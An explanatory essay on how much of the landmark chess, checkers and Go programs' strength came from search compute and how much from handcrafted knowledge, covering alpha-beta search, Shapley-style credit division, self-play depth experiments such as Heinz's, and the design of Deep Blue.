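# How much of the landmark game-playing programs' success came from computing power, and how much from handcrafted knowledge

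## What counts as computing power, what counts as knowledge, and how can credit be divided?

Researchers have written programs to play games such as chess, checkers, Go and poker since about 1950, when the mathematician Claude Shannon published a plan for a chess program. Games became a favourite testing ground for artificial intelligence because the rules are fixed and the results are clear. A few programs became landmarks. Chinook, a checkers program from the University of Alberta, took the man-machine world title in 1994, when the champion Marion Tinsley resigned for health reasons after six draws. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016. A year later, DeepMind's AlphaZero beat leading programs in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, starting from only the rules.

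Some people conclude from the history of game-playing programs that faster machines drive progress in AI and that human expertise matters less and less. Others conclude that each winning machine depended on a great deal of expert labour. Both can cite Deep Blue's match, because the machine examined about 200 million chess positions a second and its builders also gave it extensive chess knowledge, which they adjusted between games. Settling the disagreement takes a clear list of what goes into such a program and a rule for dividing the credit, and the rule is harder to work out.

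### The parts of a game program

In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan divides a chess program into three parts. A move generator encodes the rules and lists the legal moves in a position. An evaluation function scores a position without looking ahead. The search plays out moves and replies, and uses the scores at the end of each line to choose a move.

In the classical design, people write the evaluation function by hand. A pawn counts 100 points, a knight or bishop 300 to 350, a rook about 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000. The program then adds or subtracts points for details such as a weak pawn, an exposed king or a piece with little room to move. The score is a weighted sum, v(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …, where each feature φ measures one property of the position s and each weight w sets how much that property matters. Stockfish, the open-source program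 that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, worked this way. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) lists its features, which include material, pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces. People chose these features, but the weights came partly from people and partly from automatic tuning, so even the most obviously human part of a classical program is partly a product of computation.

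Many strong programs also use two kinds of stored answers. An opening book holds good moves for the first phase of the game, often taken from expert play. An endgame table holds the exact outcome of every position with only a few pieces left. The largest chess tables Regan describes cover positions with up to seven pieces and take up 140 terabytes, although the rules behind them are short enough to fit on a postcard.

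### Looking ahead

Programmers measure search depth in plies, where one ply is one move by one player. The basic search method is minimax, which works back from the scores at the end of the search to the present position, choosing the best move for the program on its own turns and the worst move for the program on the opponent's turns. Hsu (1999), the designer of Deep Blue's chips, points out that with enough computing power, minimax would be sufficient. The search would run to the end of every game, so the evaluation function would need only three values, for a win, a draw and a loss. Programs use chess knowledge because they cannot search that far.

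A typical chess position offers 30 to 40 legal moves. Minimax examines about b^d positions, where b is the number of moves per position (the branching factor) and d is the search depth in plies. With b = 35 and d = 12, that is about 3.4 billion billion positions, too many to examine during a game.

Alpha-beta search finds the same move with far less work. Suppose the program has already found a decent move and is considering another, and the first reply it examines wins its queen for nothing. It can reject the new move at once, because a better reply would only make that move worse. The program keeps two bounds as it searches. Alpha is the score it can already guarantee itself, and beta is the score to which the opponent can already hold it. A line that falls outside these bounds cannot change the choice of move. If the program always examines the best move first, the number of positions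 drops to about b^(d/2), which for b = 35 and d = 12 is 35^6, or about 1.8 billion. The same machine can then look roughly twice as deep.

The saving from alpha-beta depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If the worst moves come first, alpha-beta examines as many positions as plain minimax. Programmers get a good order from rules of thumb, such as starting with captures of the most valuable piece by the least valuable attacker, so a little chess knowledge makes a general method efficient.

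Other search refinements take risks that alpha-beta does not. Regan credits two of them, late move reductions and null-move pruning, with much of the gain from chess software. Late move reductions search the moves far down the list to a smaller depth. Null-move pruning gives the losing side an extra turn and abandons the line if that side still stands badly. Good cutoffs alone leave the program with an effective branching factor of about 6, and late move reductions can push it below 2. Quiescence search instead extends the look-ahead, following captures until the position calms down. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search matched one without it that searched four plies deeper. The extension multiplies the number of positions by two to four, whereas four more plies can multiply it by a thousand.

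Monte Carlo tree search gives up the attempt to cover every move to a fixed depth. It grows a tree by repeated sampling, and *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of the method, breaks each round into four phases. In selection, the program walks down the existing tree from the current position until it reaches the edge. In expansion, it adds new positions there. In evaluation, it estimates who stands better in them. In backpropagation, it carries the estimates back up the path and updates the running record of every move along the way. A popular rule for the selection phase picks the move a that maximises

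W(s,a)/N(s,a) + c·√(ln N(s) / N(s,a)),

where W(s,a) counts the wins so far after move a in position s, N(s,a) counts how often the search has tried that move, N(s) counts visits to the position, and c is a constant. The left-hand term favours moves that have done well. The right-hand term grows for moves that the search has neglected. As *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), another review, describes it, the tree becomes lopsided, deep along promising lines and thin elsewhere. In its early form the method needed no evaluation function at all, because the program could judge a position by playing random moves until the game ended.

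AlphaZero combined this kind of search with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose parameters a computer adjusts from examples. The network takes a position s and returns two outputs, (p, v) = f(s). The policy output p assigns a probability to each move and steers the search towards the likely good ones. The value output v estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and replaces the handwritten evaluation function. Some programs use a separate network for each output, called a policy network and a value network. AlphaZero started from random parameters and learned both outputs by self-play, using tree search to choose the moves in games against itself. Training then adjusted the network so that v came closer to the actual result and p came closer to the moves the search had favoured. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network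 better examples.

Positions searched per second is a useful measure for comparing two versions of one program, but a poor one for comparing programs with different designs. AlphaZero examined 80 thousand chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish. That does not mean it used a thousandth of the computing power, because each position had to pass through a deep network. Deep Blue's speed is also hard to compare with that of other programs, since Hsu estimates that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what one of his chips did for a single position.

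### The rating scale

To divide up a program's strength one has to measure it, and the usual measure is the Elo rating. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

with a win as 1 and a draw as one half. For a lead of 200 points this gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 1/1.316, or 0.76, so the stronger player should collect about 76 points from 100 games. A lead of 400 points gives 91.

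Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and equal differences imply equal odds, but not equal effort or progress. Silver and colleagues note that the many draws in top-level chess compress the scale compared with shogi or Go. Regan argues that chess ratings may even have a ceiling. Against an engine that drew one game in ten with any opponent and lost the rest, a perfect player would score 95 percent. That corresponds to a lead of about 510 points, and no player could have a larger lead. A gain of 100 points late in the history of chess programs may therefore have taken more work, by people or machines, than the same gain early on.

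### Five ingredients

The landmark programs' success had at least five ingredients, rather than the two that "computing power versus knowledge" suggests, and most arguments about the programs go wrong by merging some of these ingredients.

- Search compute is the computation a program spends while it chooses a move in a game.
- Training compute is the computation that goes into learning an evaluation or a choice of moves before play starts.
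- General algorithms are methods that do not depend on the particular game, such as alpha-beta search, Monte Carlo tree search and self-play learning.
- Handcrafted knowledge consists of facts and rules about one game that people write into the program, such as evaluation features.
- Human game data consists of records of games between people, from which a program can learn or tune itself.

The computing power a program uses in training can differ greatly from what it uses in play. AlphaZero played its matches on a single machine with four TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks. Nearly all of its computation took place in training, when Silver and colleagues used 5,000 TPUs to generate games of self-play and another 64 to adjust the network.

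Some cases are hard to classify as either computing power or knowledge. Deep Blue's chips had chess evaluation rules built into their circuits, so they supplied both search compute and handcrafted knowledge. Chinook's endgame tables held exact knowledge of checkers, which computers had worked out from the rules by brute force. AlphaZero's network also holds a great deal of chess knowledge, all of it learned through computation during training.

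Each such item can be classified by who produced its content and when the computation took place. Deep Blue's evaluation rules then count as handcrafted knowledge, and the speed at which its chips applied them counts as search compute. An experimenter could in principle separate the two by running the same rules on slower hardware. Chinook's tables are closest to training compute, though strictly speaking no learning took place. These classifications affect comparisons between programs. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed a contest between old and new chess programs that would exclude endgame tables, opening books and learned heuristics whenever they took more computation than the older program's builders could have afforded. Otherwise, he argued, the comparison could greatly overstate what human research had achieved.

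The line between general algorithms and knowledge is also unclear. Silver and colleagues describe quiescence search as specialised to the domain because it relies on the idea that captures make a position unstable. That idea is useful in chess, shogi and checkers but useless in a game without captures. Whether we count quiescence search as an algorithm or as knowledge changes the totals for every classical chess program, and no fact about the program settles the choice.

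### Why credit depends on the order of counting

Even with perfect labels a difficulty remains, and an invented program shows it best. It starts with a rating of 2,000. Its builders then give it faster hardware and better knowledge, and it reaches 2,500. Suppose they also tested each change alone:

| | Old knowledge | Better knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Old hardware | 2,000 | 2,150 |
| Faster hardware | 2,200 | 2,500 |

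The hardware's share of the 500-point gain depends on which change is added first. If the hardware is added first, the program goes from 2,000 to 2,200, so the hardware gets credit for 200 points and the knowledge for the other 300. If the knowledge is added first, the program goes to 2,150, and the hardware then raises it to 2,500, so the hardware gets credit for 350 points and the knowledge for only 150. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the two changes help each other. Separately they would add 200 and 150 points, or 350 in total, and the other 150 points appear only when both are present.

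The same 150 points distort ablations, experiments that remove or change one component to measure what it contributes. The finished program loses 350 points without the faster hardware and 300 without the better knowledge, and these losses add up to 650, more than the whole improvement. Builders who publish only ablations of their finished program will therefore tend to overstate every component when the components reinforce one another. If the components can stand in for one another, each looks nearly worthless because the others make up for its removal.

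A standard remedy is to average over all the orders. The result is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. In the invented case the hardware earns (200 + 350)/2 = 275 points and the knowledge (300 + 150)/2 = 225. For k ingredients, with v(S) as the strength that a set S of them achieves, ingredient i receives

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

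where S runs over every set that leaves out i. The bracket with the factorials is just the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Economists and engineers meet the same problem elsewhere. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a paper about bank forecasting, makes the point that every ordering gives an exact but different split, and that the Shapley value keeps the total while removing the dependence on order.

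The averaging is fair in that it treats both orders alike and so gives each side half of the 150 shared points, but it is still a convention, and nothing in the program makes that division truer than another. The result also depends on how finely the contributions are divided. Suppose the better knowledge consists of two pieces, each useless without the other. Hardware then joins first, second or last equally often, and adds 200, 200 or 350 points. Its average falls from 275 to 250, even though the program is unchanged. For some questions, the average is the wrong number. Faster hardware would add 200 points to the old program with its old knowledge, and the finished program would lose 350 points on the old machine.

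In practice, builders usually upgrade the machine and the knowledge together, so history supplies only the 2,000 and the 2,500 and leaves the table's other two cells blank. With five ingredients, a complete table has 32 cells. Researchers can fill the gaps with new experiments or with a fitted formula. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fits a formula for the accuracy of image-recognition programs as a function of year, data and compute, then averages over the six possible orders. It attributes between 25 and 71 percent of the improvement to better algorithms, depending on which two programs are compared. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applies a Shapley split to programs that predict text, and finds weak evidence that growth in compute has mattered more than algorithms since 2014. Such percentages depend on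 how well the formula estimates combinations that nobody built, such as a 2012 design with a 2022 computing budget. These combinations are easier to test in games, because anyone with a copy of an old program can run it on a new computer and count the wins.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Another approach measures every improvement in computing power instead of rating points. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement as C′/C, where C is the compute used by the system being improved and C′ is the estimated compute that system would need to reach the higher score without the improvement. The paper's definition concerns training compute, but the same ratio works with search compute for a game program. It then measures how many times more computation the old program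 needs to match the new one.

Suppose the invented program's new hardware was eight times as fast as the old. That is three doublings of speed, which together added 200 points, or about 67 points each. On the old hardware, the better knowledge was worth 150 points, or 2.25 doublings, so its compute-equivalent gain was about 4.8. On the new hardware, the same knowledge is worth 300 points. If each doubling still added 67 points, the old program would need another 4.5 doublings to match it, for a gain of about 23. But in chess programs, each further doubling generally adds less than the one before. If each doubling added only 30 points beyond a rating of 2,200, the old program would need ten more, and the gain would be about 1,000. If the old program could never get past 2,400 on any machine, no amount of compute would match the improvement, and the gain would be undefined.

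Hardware's share of the credit for the whole upgrade therefore depends on how it is measured, even though the program and its games stay the same. The Shapley split in rating points gives hardware 55 percent. Counted in doublings on the new machine, hardware supplied 3 out of 7.5, or 40 percent, if returns stay constant, and 3 out of 13, or 23 percent, if they diminish as above.

The two measures agree if every doubling of compute adds the same number of points at every level and the improvement acts as a fixed multiplier on compute. The contributions then add, the order of counting makes no difference, and shares of points equal shares of doublings. The measures differ when returns diminish, when an improvement is worth more on a bigger machine than on a small one, or when the old method stops improving altogether. Game programs regularly break at least one of the conditions for agreement.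 In a small example from chess, Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, found that a 2013 version of Stockfish needed five doublings of compute to match a 2021 version, but three of those doublings, an eightfold increase, closed only half of the rating gap.

The speed-up from alpha-beta search grows with the number of positions a program examines. A program that examines a million positions with well-ordered alpha-beta would have to examine about a million million with plain minimax, a millionfold speed-up. For a program that examines 40 billion positions per move, as Deep Blue did, Hsu puts the speed-up at up to 40 billion. Because faster computers make alpha-beta more valuable, no single number can measure its contribution to chess, and it is hard to say whether the credit for a deep search belongs to the algorithm or to the hardware.

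For this reason Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C): the new method needs C/f(C) to match what the old method achieves with C. They compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute at an easy target and 29 times less at a harder one. Erdil and Besiroglu found that progress also depended on the target in image recognition, where the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every 7.7 months at 60 percent accuracy and every 0.7 months at 88 percent. A high target makes new methods look better because the old ones can barely reach it with any amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues also found that multiplying the gains from separate tests of several improvements predicted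 a combined gain of 21.7, while the measured gain was 7.9.

Christiano proposed a contest that would measure this weakness. He wanted to match the programs twice, once by slowing the new program's computer until the old program on its own hardware was evenly matched with it, and once by speeding up the old program's computer until it caught the new program on modern hardware. In his made-up example, the new program might win with 1 percent of the old hardware, while the old one might need 10,000 times the new hardware. Software's contribution would then be a factor of 100 in the first match and 10,000 in the second. The ratio between them, another factor of 100, would measure how much the new program's advantage depends on a faster computer.

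## How much strength does deeper search add when a program's knowledge stays the same?

Programmers can measure how much extra search helps by making a program play a copy of itself. Both copies have the same evaluation function, opening book and search rules, but one looks a ply deeper or gets twice as much time. The score of the copy that searches more, converted into Elo points, gives the value of the extra search. Earlier comparisons did not hold knowledge constant. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Monroe Newborn plotted the tournament results of different chess programs against the number of positions each examined per move, but a program that searched more positions might also have had better chess knowledge.

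### Belle and the case for faster chips

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon began building Belle, a computer that only played chess, at Bell Laboratories in 1977. By 1980 its special circuits for generating moves and scoring positions let it examine 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. In 1982 Thompson reported 20-game matches between versions of Belle that searched 3 and 4 plies, 4 and 5 plies, and so on up to 8. The 4-ply version scored 16 of 20 points against the 3-ply version, a lead of about 240 Elo points. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000), which reviews the early experiments, reports an average gain of 246 points per ply over the five matches. In 1983 Condon and Thompson ran a 300-game tournament among versions that searched 4 to 9 plies and found an average gain of 217 points per ply, with a faint sign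 that the gains shrank beyond 6 plies.

Each extra ply multiplied Belle's computation by about 5.5, or roughly 2.5 doublings, so 246 points per ply comes to about 100 points per doubling. A designer who made a chess machine 5.5 times as fast could therefore expect to gain 200 points or more without adding any chess knowledge. Regan points out that designers needed such forecasts because they had few opportunities to test their machines against the best human players.

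Thompson later recalled that Belle searched 8 plies and played at about 2,300, and that in the early 1980s he had roughly calculated that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could contend for the world title. Searching four or five more plies would take about 900 to 5,000 times Belle's speed, or roughly 150 million to 800 million positions a second. Deep Blue reached 200 million in 1997. Thompson's forecast allowed for some flattening, since at 217 points per ply Belle would have needed only two more plies to reach 2,700, about the world champion's rating at the time. He expected the curve of rating against search depth to level off eventually, but Belle was still on its steep part and he could not tell where it would bend.

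### Hitech and Lotech

In their 1990 paper *Measuring the Performance Potential of Chess Programs*, Hans Berliner, Gordon Goetsch, Murray Campbell and Carl Ebeling varied knowledge as well as search depth. They compared their own chess machine, Hitech, with Lotech, a version with much of the chess knowledge removed. Each program played at six depths, from 4 to 9 plies. Each of the twelve resulting versions played 16 games against every other, for a total of 1,056 games. On average, Hitech gained 195 rating points per ply and Lotech gained 232.

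Over the five steps from 4 to 9 plies, Hitech gained about 975 points and Lotech about 1,160, so extra depth made up for part of Lotech's missing knowledge. A likely reason is that deep search can find by calculation what a rule would identify immediately. For example, a program without a rule for unstoppable pawns can still discover that a pawn will become a queen if it searches as far as the queening move. In the invented program of the previous section, better hardware and better knowledge reinforced each other, but here they partly replaced each other.

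The evidence is thin, however. Heinz notes signs of shrinking gains from 6 plies onwards in these ratings but no clear trend after that, and concludes that the results are not statistically significant.

### Why chess seemed to differ from checkers and Othello

In chess, the version of a program that searched one ply deeper scored 70 to 80 percent against the shallower version at every depth up to 9 plies. With The Turk, a chess program from the University of Alberta, the deeper version's score even rose steadily from 6 plies onwards. Researchers generally expected the gains from deeper search to taper off, as they did in Othello and checkers, where each further ply brought a smaller benefit. Chinook's builders found this in checkers when they tested their program at increasing depths.

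Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, tried to fit all three games into one account. They started from two extremes: a program with perfect knowledge, which would not need to search, and a program that could search to the end of every game, which would not need knowledge. Real programs lie between the two. On a graph of search against knowledge, a curve can join all the combinations that play equally well, and its slope at any point is the rate at which a builder can trade one for the other. If search has diminishing returns, a program that already searches deeply needs much more search to make up for a small loss of knowledge.

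Junghanns and Schaeffer supported their revised version of this graph with experiments in chess, Othello and checkers, using a measure they called the "noisy oracle". In computer science, an oracle is an imagined source of correct answers, and a noisy one is sometimes wrong. They concluded that the straight line in chess was misleading and came from properties of chess and chess programs, and that the general tradeoff still held.

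*Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) argues that chess programs searching up to 9 plies make so many mistakes that the mistakes hide the diminishing returns. It also points to the unusual length of self-play games. A simple calculation shows how frequent mistakes and long games could together hide the decline. If one extra ply lets a program avoid a serious mistake on 5 percent of its moves, the chance that it does so at least once in a 65-move game is 1 − 0.95^65, or 96 percent. If the benefit falls by half, to 2.5 percent of moves, the chance is still 81 percent. At 1 percent it is 48 percent. The value of the extra ply can therefore fall a long way before the match score falls much, and then the score drops quickly.

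The explanation is plausible, but Heinz did not think their evidence for it would pass strict statistical tests. He looked for diminishing returns directly in match results, using many more games.

### Heinz's 17,150 games

Heinz argued that the matches in the earlier experiments were too short. With n games and a scoring rate w, the standard error of the score is √(w(1 − w)/n). A program that scores 75 percent over 20 games has a standard error of 9.7 percentage points, so its true scoring rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 56 to 94 percent, which is a lead of about 40 to 480 rating points. That much noise would hide a gradual decline from 240 points to 200. Heinz calculated that each match needed at least 1,000 games to test for diminishing returns with 95 percent confidence. The largest earlier fixed-depth experiment had 80 games per match. The checkers programmer Fierz (2003), in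 *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, made the same criticism of Chinook's 40-game matches, though his own repeat of the experiment supported the original conclusion.

Heinz chose Fritz 6, a leading commercial program that other researchers could buy and run, and played the games over several months on ordinary PCs. He first had Fritz play itself 2,500 times with both sides searching 8 plies. White scored 51.4 percent, which satisfied him that the opening book was fair. He then ran seven matches in which one side searched a ply deeper than the other, and the two sides played each opening twice, swapping colours for the second game.

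| Depths in plies | Games | Deeper side won | Drawn | Deeper side lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
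| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

The gain from an extra ply fell by half, from 169 points to 84. The 95 percent ranges for the two shallowest matches lie entirely above those for the four deepest, so a constant gain does not fit the data. The exact shape of the decline is less certain. Heinz acknowledged that the results could fit one constant gain up to 8 plies and a smaller one after that, though he thought this highly unlikely.

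Heinz's method was also cautious, because it counts two draws as one win and one loss, which exaggerates the scatter of the results when half the games end in draws. For the match between 12 and 11 plies, he gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, but counting each draw as half a point gives about 1.0. Haworth (2003) recalculated the confidence levels in *Self Play: Statistical Significance* and found that they appeared to be better than Heinz had stated.

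The deeper side lost about 11 percent of the games at nearly every depth, and the change as depth increased came almost entirely from wins that became draws. Some of the decline in the benefit of an extra ply may therefore reflect how often good chess ends in a draw, as one would expect from Regan's argument about a rating ceiling. Counting only decisive games, the deeper side won 1,643 and lost 291 at 7 plies against 6, a lead of about 300 rating points. At 12 plies against 11, it won 375 and lost 125, a lead of about 190. By this measure, the benefit of an extra ply fell by 37 percent, compared with 50 percent when draws are included, so draws explain part of the decline but leave much of it unexplained.

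The returns from deeper search diminish when each extra ply is compared with the one before. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Depth* page records the objection that going from 5 to 6 plies is a 20 percent increase in depth and should therefore be compared with going from 10 to 12. By that standard Heinz's experiment found no decline, since his last two gains add up to 185 points, more than the 159 at the shallow end. But single plies are the right comparison for judging how much strength faster hardware adds, because they represent roughly equal multiples of computing power. Going from 5 to 6 plies multiplies the work by roughly the same factor as going from 11 to 12, while going from 10 to 12 multiplies it by about the square of that factor.

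### How knowledge changes the value of depth

Matches at great depth take a long time, so researchers also use a cheaper test, which they call a go-deep experiment. They give a program a set of positions and count how often its preferred move changes when it searches one ply further. Newborn proposed in 1985 that the rating gain follows this rate of change:

RI(d + 1) = [BC(d + 1) / BC(d)] · RI(d),

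where RI(d + 1) is the rating improvement from searching d + 1 plies instead of d, and BC(d) is the share of positions in which the best move at depth d differs from the best move at depth d − 1. If a program changes its mind half as often, the gain from a ply should be half as large. Heinz objected that a program could switch back and forth between two equally good moves for ever without playing any better. He preferred to count only "fresh" moves, which the program had not favoured at any smaller depth.

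Early go-deep experiments did not settle the question. Robert Hyatt and Newborn found in 1997 that Hyatt's program Crafty changed its move in 15 to 17 percent of positions at every depth from 9 to 14 plies, with hardly any decline. Steenhuisen (2005) ran Crafty to 20 plies and found that the chance of a new best move fell exponentially with depth, at a rate that depended on the positions he used.

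Guid and Bratko (2007), in *Factors Affecting Diminishing Returns for Searching Deeper*, explained much of the disagreement. They ran Crafty and a stronger program, Rybka, on more than 40,000 positions from world championship games, at depths from 2 to 12 plies. The programs settled on a move at shallower depths when one side was clearly winning than when the position was balanced, so a test set with many lopsided positions would show a steeper decline in move changes as depth increased. Where White was ahead by less than a pawn, Crafty changed its move in 36 percent of positions when the search went from 2 to 3 plies, and in 23 percent when it went from 11 to 12. A third of those late changes, or about 7 or 8 positions out of 100, were to moves Crafty had not preferred at any shallower depth.

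Rybka was rated more than 250 points above Crafty, and Guid and Bratko think the likely reason is a better evaluation function. Rybka changed its move less often than Crafty at every depth, in 29 percent of the roughly balanced positions at the shallowest depth and 19 percent at the deepest. A program that usually finds the right move in a shallow search gains less from searching deeper. In a journal version of the work, Guid and Bratko added a third program, Shredder, and again concluded that the quality of the evaluation function affects the diminishing returns from deeper search.

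Sadikov and Bratko (2007), in *Search Versus Knowledge Revisited Again*, had already made a stronger claim, that the amount of a program's knowledge determines when diminishing returns begin. They used endgames with few pieces, where a program can search to almost any depth, and found that returns begin to diminish earlier for a more knowledgeable program. The comparison of Crafty and Rybka only partly supports this claim. Rybka's rate of change was lower than Crafty's, but between the shallowest and the deepest step it fell by a similar proportion, 34 percent against Crafty's 36, so Rybka's returns did not begin to diminish any sooner. Better knowledge probably does reduce the value of each ply, as the results for Hitech and Lotech also suggest. The evidence that it makes returns diminish earlier comes mainly from the endgames.

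### Why a program's lead over its own copy exaggerates

All the rating gains so far come from matches between versions of one program, and such gains tend to be larger than the same extra search would bring against other opponents. Two copies with the same evaluation function misjudge the same positions. If both overrate an attack on the king, the mistake favours neither side, and the difference in search depth decides a large share of the games. Against an unrelated program, the mistakes no longer cancel, so the deeper copy may reach positions that its opponent evaluates more accurately, and searching one more ply will often fail to correct a wrong rule.

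The idea behind Elo's original model can be used to quantify the effect. In that model, a player's performance varies randomly from game to game around a fixed average, and the player who performs better wins. If two players' performances each have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). Shared misjudgments make ρ positive, so the difference varies less and the better player wins more reliably. If ρ is one half, the standard deviation of the difference falls to √0.5, or about 0.71, of its value for uncorrelated performances, and a 50-point advantage against unrelated opponents becomes about 70 points against a copy of the program.

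The true correlation will differ from program to program, and Heinz describes the size of self-play rating differences as unresolved. If self-play exaggerates these differences by about the same amount at every depth, it changes the height of the curve but not its slope, and his finding of diminishing returns still holds. But the exaggeration makes Belle's 246 points per ply a poor guide to how many points the same hardware would have added against human grandmasters.

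### Elo points per doubling

Points per ply also become hard to compare across the decades, because each extra ply came to need less additional computation. Late move reductions and similar methods cut the branching factor, which the chess programmer Ed Schröder estimated at about 2 for his program ProDeo, against 5.5 for Belle. In *Diminishing return*, Schröder found that searching 15 plies took ProDeo almost exactly twice as long as searching 14 and was worth 93 points. That is far less than Belle's gain per ply but nearly the same per doubling of search time. The match had only 101 games, however, so by Heinz's formula the gain could be anywhere from about 30 to 170 points.

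| Program | Conditions | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Belle, about 1980 | Self-play, 3 to 8 plies | about 100 |
| TechMate, 1988 | Self-play on two Atari home computers | 156 |
| Zugzwang, 1994 | Self-play, nine doublings in a row | 109 |
| ProDeo | Self-play, 14 and 15 plies | 93 |
| Frozen neural network with tree search, 2026 | Against a ladder of Stockfish opponents, up to 12,800 simulations | about 55 |
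| Strongest engines, 2026 | Forum estimate | close to 0 |

The figure of 55 comes from *Efficient Thinking*, a paper its author posted for comment on TalkChess, a forum for chess programmers. The network's parameters are frozen, so its knowledge stays the same, and the rating comes from games against another program, which avoids the exaggerated gains that self-play produces. Each simulation is one round of Monte Carlo tree search. At a rate of 55, ten times as much search compute would add about 180 points, enough to score 74 percent against the same program with the original compute.

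The gains for the strongest programs have fallen much further. In the forum thread *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*, the chess programming enthusiast Kai Laskos estimated that doubling the thinking time added around 70 rating points and predicted that this would fall to 50 by 2017. In another thread, *Doubling of time control*, he extrapolated from games that the program Komodo played against itself. He estimated that at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800 on CCRL, a widely used list of engine ratings, every game would end in a draw and a doubling would add nothing. He later withdrew some of his more general statements about how ratings and draws are related. In March 2026 Uri Blass wrote in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that the top engines gained almost nothing from a doubling that had once added about 70 points. These judgments by experienced hobbyists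 carry less weight than a controlled experiment, but they agree with Heinz's table, where wins turned into draws as both sides searched deeper.

Extra search may still find better moves even when the gain in this sense is zero. From the normal starting position, an opponent of nearly the same strength already plays well enough to draw, so better moves no longer change the result. Blass suggested that engines might again gain more from extra speed if chess had rules that prevented draws, or a board with more ranks.

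## How much of Deep Blue's win over Kasparov came from its chips?

Belle's results gave chess programmers a reason to build faster machines, and Hsu took the idea further than anyone else. As a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University in the mid-1980s, he designed a chip that generated chess moves using a refined version of Belle's circuit. He and his fellow students built two machines around it, ChipTest and Deep Thought, and IBM hired part of the group in 1989 to develop the machine that became Deep Blue. On its history page *Deep Blue*, IBM attributes the machine's chess strength to "brute force computing power". But Hsu said in a 1998 talk that the key to success was the evaluation function, according to Fotland's (1998) report *Deep Blue chip talk*.

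### Speed and knowledge grew together

In 1988 Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. Kasparov beat it easily in an exhibition match in October 1989, and its team then estimated how fast it would have to be to match him. In *Deep Blue System Overview*, Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995) put Deep Thought about 350 rating points behind Kasparov and added another 200 because he had studied its games. At roughly 200 points per ply, it needed to search three plies deeper to close the 550-point gap. Each extra ply required six times as much searching, so its speed had to rise from 700,000 positions a second to 700,000 × 6³, or about 150 million.

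Deep Blue came close to that speed in 1997 and won narrowly, which fits a forecast based on speed alone, but by then the team had changed much more than the speed. The paper *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) lists each successive machine's speed and the number of groups of chess features it could evaluate.

| Machine | First played | Chess processors | Positions per second | Feature groups |
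|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 1 | 50,000 | 1 |
| ChipTest-m | 1987 | 1 | 400,000 | 1 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2–6 | 0.7–2 million | 4 |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14–24 | 4–7 million | 4 |
| Deep Blue, first version | 1996 | 216 | 50–100 million | 32 |
| Deep Blue, second version | 1997 | 480 | 100–200 million | 38 |
| Deep Blue Jr. | 1997 | 24 | 20–30 million | 38 |

From ChipTest to the second Deep Blue, speed grew by a factor of 2,000 to 4,000, or 11 to 12 doublings, while the number of feature groups rose from 1 to 38. The largest increase in knowledge, from 4 groups to 32, came with the same new chip that made the machine more than ten times as fast. A plot of playing strength against speed for these machines would therefore mix the effects of speed and knowledge, as Newborn's did.

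The team sometimes gave up speed for knowledge. Deep Thought 2's evaluation circuits could not recognise bishops of opposite colours, a feature that makes a drawn endgame much more likely. The programmers added this and similar features in software, which slowed the machine and caused errors where the software and hardware searches met. They kept the patch because they judged these features more important.

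### What the 1997 machine contained

The second Deep Blue had 30 general-purpose IBM processors, each controlling 16 chess chips. According to Hsu, in a typical 12-ply search, one processor searched the first four plies, all 30 searched the next four, and the chips searched the last four and then followed captures and checks further. The processors handled less than 1 percent of the positions but controlled about two thirds of the depth.

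Deep Blue's speed depended on the position. Campbell and colleagues report about 100 million positions a second in positions full of forcing moves and close to 200 million in quiet ones. The average was 126 million over all searches longer than a minute in the 1997 match. In three minutes, the machine searched every line to an average depth of 12.2 plies.

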